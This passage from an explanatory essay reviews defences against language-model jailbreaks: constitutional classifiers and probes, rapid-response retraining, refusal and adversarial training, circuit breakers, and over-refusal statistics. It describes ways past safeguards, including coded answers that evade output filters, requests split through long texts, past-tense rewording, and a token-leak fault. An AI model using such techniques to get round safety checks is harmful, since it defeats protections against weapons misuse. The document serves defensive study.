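Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and told them how the system worked. Participants could use any technique, but Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

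Across 113 reports, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports contained more than six answers at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report contained more than five answers, and no participant got more than six across all their reports. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a fault in the installation that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

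The best reports mostly reworded a dangerous question until it looked harmless, or drew out very long answers that earned points from the automatic scorer. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people attacked the scoring because it was weaker than the safeguards. That is a fair reading of the long answers, but it is less reassuring about the rewording, which a patient attacker would also use. Many of the answers obtained by rewording were probably less useful than their scores suggest, however.

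Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with parts of the system removed. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model with no safety training and 14% on one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting figures are probably low because participants had changed the questions so much that even the model with no safety training gave poor answers. Still, on these prompts the classifiers reduced successful attacks far more than refusal training did.

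But this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons, with more permitted categories and new thresholds. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. According to Anthropic, it cut the jailbreak success rate in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. When the researchers applied the same methods to the wider set of weapons subjects, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

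People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38% figure comes from the practical version, though summaries of this work tend to cite the two numbers together. The practical version had faced only a static test, which included some attacks designed to get round classifiers but none written in response to this particular classifier.

### Reading the answer together with the question

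Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacked a practical version of the older design and found two general ways past it. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model answer in a private code, replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the output classifier could not recognise the content.

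The coded answers weaken the simplest argument for output filters. Some answers are dangerous only when combined with an agreement about what their words mean, and a filter that doesn't process the agreement can't detect the danger. Such tricks do make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this general type. The gap between the two attack scores worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests attackers could find tricks that reduce the model's capability less.

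Their answer was an exchange classifier, which reads the model's output together with the conversation that led to it. This gives up some of the separation that made classifiers attractive, because an attacker can now write an argument to influence the classifier as well as the model. In the tests, however, the extra context helped the defence more than the attack.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because that classifier can't refuse anything itself.

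In the final version, the cheap first stage is a linear probe. As the main model processes each token, it produces a long list of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds them up:

probability of harm at token t = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

where ψₜ holds the activations, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe at about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

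Training a probe to score unfinished answers takes care because two answers may open with the same harmless introduction and only one go on to dangerous instructions. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give that introduction a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw score over 16 tokens and weight each position's training error in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then carry almost no weight, so the introduction barely affects training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer carries a large penalty.

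When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines their raw scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. But the probe reads the internal states of the model that the user is trying to persuade, so it is useful only if those states still indicate harm when the model complies.

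The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
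| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions at half detail. The older designs did worse on this stricter measure. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to every question at half detail, after an average of 27 hours' work, and so did one attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the staged classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

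The fall in running cost is very large and easy to believe, but the fall in vulnerabilities is less certain because the counts are so small. One discovery in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand queries, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest design. Together, the three newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest design's rate. This is better evidence of progress, though the bounty terms, the questions and the protected model also changed.

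How much refusals improved also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. People found universal jailbreaks for the older design once it refused so little, whereas nobody had found one for the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. Some of the prototype's strength probably came from refusing so much.

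### Why most blocks hit honest users

A filter can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the messages it blocks, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The share of blocks that are correct is

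95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

Catching more harmful requests hardly changes this. Even if a filter caught all of them, only 9.1% of the requests it flagged would be harmful. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise the share to about 16%.

This also explains why it helps to work in stages. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. If that 5.5% includes nearly all the harmful requests, then at the same base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 550 of the requests that reach the second classifier is harmful.

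A filter that is wrong ten times out of eleven may still be worth having if a wrong block denies someone an answer and a missed one could help someone make a weapon. But the wrong blocks repeatedly affect the same people. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. Fable 5's biology classifier had the same problem in 2026, when many researchers complained that the model wouldn't answer innocuous questions.

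Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and updated the training data, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*. These changes cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). This supports using written rules, which a company can revise without retraining the main model. Fable 5 still routes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, which leaves legitimate virologists worse off.

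### Teaching a detector about persuasion

The filters so far look for harmful subjects. A detector could instead look for manipulation, and *Guarding the Guardrails* gives a reason to try. The early messages in a long conversation may contain nothing harmful, so a filter based on types of harm has little to detect until late, while the attempt to steer the model may show from the start.

*Guarding the Guardrails* tested GPT-5 as a jailbreak detector on 91 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which students had jailbroken a small model. GPT-5 read the user's side of each conversation and decided whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 65.9% of the attempts with a plain instruction and 78.0% when the instruction included a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attempts it had previously missed and missed 2 it had previously caught, too large a difference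 to attribute to chance.

The gain is hard to interpret because all 91 conversations were jailbreaks. A detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. Without harmless conversations in the test, we can't tell whether the taxonomy made GPT-5 better at recognising jailbreaks or just more likely to flag any conversation. The 78.0% also covers all seven families in the taxonomy, and persuasion is only one of them. GPT-5 had the taxonomy only in its instructions, with no training on labelled examples.

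GPT-5 did badly at naming the techniques in use, finding 22% of the broad families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. Training on labelled examples may not solve this. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a classifier trained to spot 23 persuasion techniques in articles and posts, to help check disinformation. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged only 23.7 out of 100 across techniques. News and propaganda differ from pleas to a chatbot, but the result suggests that persuasion techniques are hard to tell apart even for a system trained on them.

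Even a perfect persuasion detector would have to be paired with a harm detector, because honest users give reasons too. They vastly outnumber attackers, so blocking persuasive messages would produce many more false alarms than the 0.1% in the example above. A persuasion score seems more useful for choosing which conversations get a second, more careful check.

### Patching the filter after an attack

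If some jailbreaks will always get through, a defender can try to make each one work only briefly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter can learn from a single successful attack. For each of six attack strategies, they gave a language model one example and had it write about a thousand more in the same style, with different harmful requests. They then retrained an input filter, Llama Guard 2, on these imitations and a collection of harmless messages.

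The retrained filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds, averaged over three protected models, and more than 15-fold on altered versions that it had not trained on. Refusals of harmless messages rose very little. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Retraining on the observed examples alone left an average success rate of 12% across both test sets, and adding the imitations lowered it to about 1.3%. A less resource-intensive method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also did well against the original attacks but noticeably worse against altered ones.

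None of the six strategies was persuasion as such. The closest were PAIR and a method called Crescendo, which leads a conversation towards a forbidden subject in small steps. Peng and colleagues altered PAIR by adding misspellings, translated words and random characters, and altered Crescendo by encoding the user's messages. Both changes affect how the text is written but not the argument it makes. The 15-fold figure therefore provides little evidence about what happens when an attacker tries a new argument after one fails.

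Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't always enough. The defender has to notice the jailbreak first, and the experiment relies on someone being able to identify harmful answers afterwards. If one answer can do great harm, a patch the next day comes too late. The method suits cases where misuse takes a long series of exchanges, or where attackers try a new jailbreak on something minor before using it for something serious. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the retraining works might design attacks around it.

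Later work has tried to keep a filter up to date over a longer period. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated one filter on ten kinds of attack in turn, without retraining it from scratch, and reports that it learned the new attacks without forgetting the old ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small filter in live use, with 1.7 billion parameters. A set of AI agents watches the traffic for new jailbreak techniques and for harmful subjects that the filter doesn't cover. Each confirmed find starts a round of retraining, so the filter can adapt only to what the agents notice. It went through six rounds, three for techniques and three for subjects.

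Patching can also be disruptive. Punto Informatico reports that Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable because Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. When Anthropic brought the model back, it published a list of the cyber harms its classifiers do and don't cover, and a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale would help a company decide which jailbreaks justify taking a model offline and which can wait for the next update.

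### What a filter leaves uncovered

The strongest results cover only a few subjects. The red-teaming programmes above were limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its answers). Zeng and colleagues used persuasion to get help with tasks such as unauthorised legal practice and political campaigning, which none of these filters would block. General filters like Llama Guard cover more subjects, but they haven't been tested with thousands of hours of paid attacks.

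Companies can also leave traffic unscreened by accident. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A figure such as 0.05 vulnerabilities per ten thousand queries applies only where the classifier is running.

Filters may also miss harm that is spread over many answers, none of which looks dangerous on its own. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of possible weapons research. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said of these cases that people rarely ask outright for a bioweapon, and that the danger lies in specialised help that builds up gradually. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says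 it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that someone can divide a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. An exchange classifier reads the whole of one conversation, but it can't connect it with others under different accounts. Finding such a project requires monitoring across conversations, which is slower and usually happens after the answers have been sent.

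The claim that a dangerous answer is dangerous no matter what argument obtained it also has exceptions. In the earlier example, a user pleads for a woman's home address. An old friend could use the address to send her a letter and a stalker could use it to find her, but a filter can't determine from the answer which of them is asking.

The same is true of some biology. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such work can serve vaccine research or make a pathogen more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, although the work had links to a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, so the false context didn't help. But a filter that blocks by subject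 would also have blocked a legitimate vaccine team's request, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic couldn't establish what these researchers intended. They had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to other companies' more permissive models. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned under new identities.

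## The case for training the model to refuse and to reason

Safety training, unlike reminders and classifiers, changes the model's weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests, with or without external safeguards.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked flat and says that he can hear a child crying inside. The same instructions would work for a burglar. A model that refused because of that risk wouldn't have to recognise the plea as a known technique, because the risk would be the same if the user claimed to be a locksmith or a novelist. The model could still help by telling him to call the emergency services, who can open the door and find out whether the story is true.

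There are endless ways to frame a request, so no filter or training set can include them all, but there are far fewer kinds of harm. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance: the harmful intent stays the same, but a change of framing changes the answer. If r is a harmful request, and f and f′ are two framings that the model can't check, an invariant model would satisfy

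Pr(refuse | r, f) = Pr(refuse | r, f′)

This would hold for arguments that nobody has written yet, so a model with this property would amount to a fundamental fix.

Training also has practical advantages. The model already reads the whole conversation, and refusing takes no extra computing power. Developers can train it to refuse requests involving unauthorised legal practice or political campaigning, which the most heavily tested classifiers don't cover. But they can't train an understanding of harm directly, because they can only reward particular answers to particular requests.

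### What refusal training rewards

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. For each example, training minimises

−Σ log Pr(token | the request and the refusal so far)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the refusal. The model does well if it assigns a high probability to those words, and nothing in the formula concerns the reason for refusing. If every training request about burglary contains the word "burgle", a model that reacts to the word scores as well as one that reacts to the danger.

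Preference learning uses comparisons between answers. People, or another model, choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices:

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

Here σ converts the difference into a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model to give answers that raters prefer, which teaches it more than copying fixed refusals does. But the raters only compare answers to requests in the training data, so neither method directly trains the model to handle other requests.

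How well this training works then depends on how far the refusals generalise. They generalise to some extent, since models trained this way often refuse the same request in other languages, but a study of English grammar found much weaker generalisation.

### What changing the tense revealed

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 rewordings per request. They added no role-play, pleading or instructions to comply.

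GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1% of the direct requests. A single rewording that changed the tense raised this to 57%, and 20 such rewordings raised it to 88%. Within 20 tries, the attack also succeeded on 74% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for Llama 3 8B. These figures used GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rates were 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude. GPT-4o's jump after one rewording can't be due to repeated asking, so the change of tense clearly mattered.

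The future tense was less effective but still worked on 61% of requests for GPT-4o. For Claude, the success rate was only 5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events may have been more common in the training data, or that the models may treat questions about the past as more benign.

The second explanation makes the models' behaviour look a bit more reasonable, because many questions about how people once did something are about history. But usable instructions are just as dangerous when written in the past tense. A model that responded to the danger could have given the history without the instructions.

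The results by subject also suggest that refusals depended on the wording of requests. For most models, the attack worked on nearly every request about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions. It worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute to more obvious warning words in those requests. *IndicSafeEval* similarly found that persuasive prompts worked better on technical, procedural and policy topics than on hate speech. Another possible explanation is that answering a technical question is easier to justify, because people often have legitimate reasons to ask one, whereas hate speech is harmful on its face.

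Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested it on the other 50. They mixed the refusals with different amounts of ordinary conversation and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar subjects.

| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
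|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mix had the same number of refusals, but the amount of ordinary conversation fell from roughly 19,000 examples in the 2% mix to about 900 in the 30% mix. With too few ordinary examples, the model learned to refuse nearly anything that resembled the training requests. The 2% mix looks like a fairly good compromise, since Llama 3 8B had a slightly higher attack success rate (27%) but refused only 19% of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the trade-off further.

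The test requests were new, so the model had learned something general about past-tense questions. But the developers of GPT-3.5 Turbo hadn't anticipated the problem, and it could be fixed only after somebody had found it. The study covers models from 2024, and newer ones may well have learned to resist this particular rewording, so it is best treated as historical evidence of how refusal training can fail.

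### Training the model on attacks

Adversarial training looks for failures before users find them. The developer searches for attacks that work on the model, trains the model to refuse them and repeats. In its ideal form, it chooses weights to minimise

the average over harmful requests of [ the maximum over attacks of loss(model, attacked request) ]

where the loss is high if the model complies. If the developer really could find the maximum, a low loss would mean that no attack worked well. In practice, the developer substitutes the strongest attacks that their own search can find, and the model is rewarded for refusing those. Chen and colleagues recommend adding adversarial examples to preference learning, which broadens the training but has the same dependence on the search.

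If the search is narrow, training can leave a model open to other kinds of attack. The developers of the model R2D2 trained it against GCG, the method that finds meaningless strings. In tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, past-tense questions succeeded on 98% of requests for R2D2, the highest rate for any model. R2D2 was already weak, since it answered 23% of the direct requests, but its training against strings evidently gave it little protection against a readable question.

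The OpenAI models showed a similar pattern. GCG strings that had worked on another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions, scored by the same judge, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% to GPT-4o. OpenAI had largely fixed the older weakness, but GPT-4o was more vulnerable to past-tense questions, which anyone can write.

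Some developers seem to leave even known gaps open. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI found that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time, across weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one. These results are little evidence of how well adversarial training can work, but they show that users can't assume a new model has had much of it.

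Searching for persuasive attacks requires producing fluent arguments, which a language model can do much better than an algorithm that looks for strings. OpenAI now uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks and supply training data, which makes the range of attacks in training far wider. It is not yet known how much of the range of possible arguments these models cover.

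### Interrupting a harmful answer

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, a form of training that acts on a model's internal states. Ordinary refusal training teaches the model to begin its answer with a refusal. If the user persuades it to begin with something else, the rest of the harmful answer may follow. (A later section discusses why safety training can be this shallow.) A circuit breaker is meant to work even after the model has started to comply.

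The developer needs two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversation, and keeps an unchanged copy of the model for comparison. Both copies process each text, and the developer compares their activations. On harmful text, the training minimises

max(0, cosine similarity of the old and new activations)

On harmful text, the training lowers the cosine similarity between the new model's activations and the old ones that produced harmful content. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. On ordinary text, the training minimises the distance between the old and new activations, which preserves the model's normal abilities. If the new model begins a harmful answer, its activations shift away from those needed to continue it, and the answer tends to break down into nonsense.

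Training rewards the model for disrupting harmful content, largely regardless of how the request is worded. This makes the method attractive against persuasion, because the instructions for opening the lock should produce similar activations whether the user in the example mentions a crying child or a lost key. Zou and colleagues report that circuit breakers resisted kinds of attack absent from the training data, with little loss of ordinary ability, although Nasr and colleagues later bypassed them with adaptive attacks.

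Circuit breakers also have to distinguish harmful from harmless content by the model's activations. A locksmithing course and a burglar's guide could contain the same paragraph, and a circuit breaker that disrupts one would probably disrupt the other. The method therefore works best for content that almost nobody should receive.

### Reasoning over a written policy

In refusal training, a model has to infer the rules from examples. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that this is needlessly indirect and that developers should teach the model the actual rules. Their method applies to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

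The developers begin with a model trained to be helpful and give it requests along with the relevant parts of a written safety policy. For each request, the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, scores the chains of thought and answers, and the developers keep only the good ones. They then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples. The model thus learns to recall and apply the policy without being given it in the prompt.

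Fine-tuning trains the model to cite the rules in its reasoning. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy rewards answers that comply with it. The chain of thought is hidden from the judge, because rewarding it might teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

Training a model to reason about a safety policy comes closest to the ideal of basing refusals on why a request is harmful. A policy can state, for example, that claiming a profession doesn't justify a request for break-in instructions, and the model can apply that rule to professions that weren't in its training. Guan and colleagues report that their method improved resistance to jailbreaks while reducing over-refusal. They also report that the training carried over to encoded requests and other languages when its safety data included only plain English.

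Past-tense questions were a harder test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried them on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models whose chains of thought OpenAI had trained on its usage policies. With GPT-4 as judge, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests for o1-preview and 84% for o1-mini. With Llama 3 70B as judge, it succeeded on 50% for both. OpenAI's input filter for these models blocked, on average, 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

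The summaries of the models' reasoning are more informative than the rates. In successful attacks, the model often recognised that the request might be harmful but treated its historical framing as a reason to answer. A persuasive user also tries to give the model a reason to set such concerns aside, and can argue for an exception if the model reasons about exceptions.

However, the attacks did less damage than the rates suggest. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the o1 models' answers were generic or left out details, which made them less useful to an attacker than answers from earlier models. They conclude that reasoning improved safety mainly by making answers less informative, while the models refused only slightly more often. Measuring how reasoning affects a model's response to persuasion in general requires a separate experiment, which a later section covers.

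### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI made less informative answers a deliberate goal in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Refusal training teaches a model to either answer or decline each request. This works badly for dual-use questions, which have both honest and harmful uses, because the decision depends on the user's intention, which the model can't observe. A persuasive message can influence the decision by claiming a good intention.

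Safe-completion training rewards the model for the answer it gives:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. In the example of the locked flat, to use invented numbers, detailed instructions for opening the door might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. An outright refusal might score 0.2 and 1, giving 0.2. Advice to call the emergency services and the landlord might score 0.8 and 1, giving 0.8. The example shows why the model learns to look for the most useful safe answer, and why working out whether the child exists would not raise its reward.

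This should reduce the effect of persuasion, because a false story doesn't make the instructions any safer. It also gives honest users more than a refusal does. But the safety score still needs a limit on detail, and a user can argue about that too. A series of partly helpful answers may also add up to something harmful, which is less of a problem if the model refuses from the start.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of responses that don't contain disallowed content, on difficult conversations from real use. Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category.

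### What the system cards of autumn 2026 report

Astra's training combined reasoning, safe completions and new methods for resisting attacks. OpenAI tested the model, without classifiers around it, against a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models. The table shows the share of attack prompts that each model refused. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September.

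| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra is enormous partly because OpenAI designed the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, which were therefore bound to do badly. The table is better evidence that attacks which used to work now mostly fail than of how much the models differ.

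It also provides some evidence of generalisation. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Even if all of Astra's failures were in that half, it would have refused about 95% of the unfamiliar attacks in the high-risk biology category and 83% in cybersecurity. This is much better than R2D2's result and suggests that training against a variety of fluent attacks generalises better than training against one kind of string.

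This test is still static, but OpenAI also ran long conversations in which attackers could adapt to the model's answers. The model passed only if it avoided giving harmful help in all n attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models here too, against attackers "quite different" from the ones in training. But all the attackers were OpenAI's own, and the company groups the static results by subject, so they don't show how Astra does against persuasion in particular, or against a simple change of tense.

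The improvement also didn't extend to every test. On one based on ordinary cybersecurity chats, Astra's safety score was 0.970, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the trained refusals as one layer of the company's safeguards, which still include classifiers and offline detection.

The gains did not carry over automatically to the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) introduced two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response, but that this only partly solved the problem. If training had given the models a stable understanding of harm, one might expect a more capable model from the same company to keep it. The regression suggests that robustness depends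 on details of the training that developers have to get right each time.

Anthropic gives a favourable but less detailed account of Claude Opus 5, which it released in July. It says the model kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

### What the training costs honest users

Two public tests measure over-refusal directly. *XSTest* (2024), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, contains harmless questions that share alarming words with harmful ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. It pairs these with unsafe questions, so a model can't score well by answering everything. Cui, Chiang and colleagues built the larger *OR-Bench* (2024) by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still looked suspicious. They found that models that refused more harmful requests generally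 also refused more harmless ones.

Both tests mainly catch models that react to surface features. Neither focuses on honest users who explain their reasons, the group that training against persuasion is most likely to affect. A model could therefore score well on XSTest even if it has learned to distrust users who say they are nurses.

The current figures come mostly from developers' own tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than its predecessors at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. On biology, Astra gave safe responses to 97.0% of dual-use prompts, up from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 2.2% of harmless prompts, up from 1.1%. GPT-6 Sol refused 3.6% of the harmless prompts and GPT-6 Luna 4.2%. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's success against jailbreaks may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including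 legitimate ones.

An outside group, SecureBio, found a larger change when it tested Astra with its biology safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. These differences reflect the safeguards as well as the training.

Refusal rates on harmless requests are lower for Claude models, but they come from different questions, so comparing the companies would be misleading. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* lists rates of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.78% of requests that broke the rules, which left little room for improvement there. The blogger considers the 0.23% acceptable, partly because users have traditionally been able to persuade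 Claude to reverse a mistaken refusal.

If a nurse explains her job and Claude then answers a question it had at first refused, the model is responding to persuasion as it should. But someone who falsely claims to be a nurse benefits from the same flexibility. Removing it would block the impostor and would also leave the nurse without an answer.

### Training a model to accept good arguments

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) examines this trade-off in conversations where someone tries to change a model's answer to a factual question. A good model should keep a right answer under pressure and give up a wrong one when corrected.

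Researchers generated training data by having two language models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, the researchers sampled several replies, producing a tree of conversations, and checked which branches led to the correct answer. They then used preference learning to make the better replies more likely. The better reply was sometimes to hold firm and sometimes to change the answer.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models trained only on examples of resisting persuasion also rejected valid corrections, while models trained only on examples of accepting it became easier to mislead. They got the best results by combining both kinds of examples, which they call persuasion-balanced training. This method rewards a model for agreeing only when the persuader is right, so the model can't do well by always agreeing or always resisting.

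This has not been tested as a defence against jailbreaks. The developer can look up the correct answer to a trivia question and use it to decide which reply to reward. With the locked flat, the developer would need to know whether there really was a child inside, and can't tell from the text of the request. Learning which factual claims to accept is also a different skill from deciding which actions a claim would justify, since the model might believe the user completely and still have good reason to withhold the instructions.

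*On-Policy Consistency Training* applies one method to both jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. For jailbreaks, the training uses 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, each paired with a version rewritten by PAIR. A "teacher" receives the plain request and refuses it, while a "student" receives the rewritten one. Training pushes the student towards the teacher's response, so the student is rewarded for answering as if the framing weren't there.

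This trains invariance directly, and PAIR's fluent prompts are much closer to persuasion than GCG's strings are. The test uses 100 different harmful requests in the same format, so it can show that the training generalises to new requests but, like the test of the tuned summariser, not whether it generalises to a new kind of argument.

The jailbreak data also contain only harmful requests, so the student never sees a case where a reason ought to change the answer. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' terms, this is resistance training. That is fine for requests that nobody should get help with. But under full invariance, the nurse would get the same answer as an anonymous stranger, despite her explanation.

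A model can also consider information other than the user's argument. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Users can't remove the flag by pleading with the model, so this part of the decision is harder to influence through persuasion. But the flag doesn't stop an attacker whom OpenAI hasn't noticed yet or help an honest nurse with a new account.

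## The case that patches cannot be enough

Reminders, classifiers and refusal training make a model less likely to give a harmful answer, but they do not remove its ability to explain, for example, how to make a toxin. The model still serves anyone who opens a conversation, and whether it helps them depends largely on what they write. The developer's defences therefore have to hold against every possible argument, since an attacker needs only one that works.

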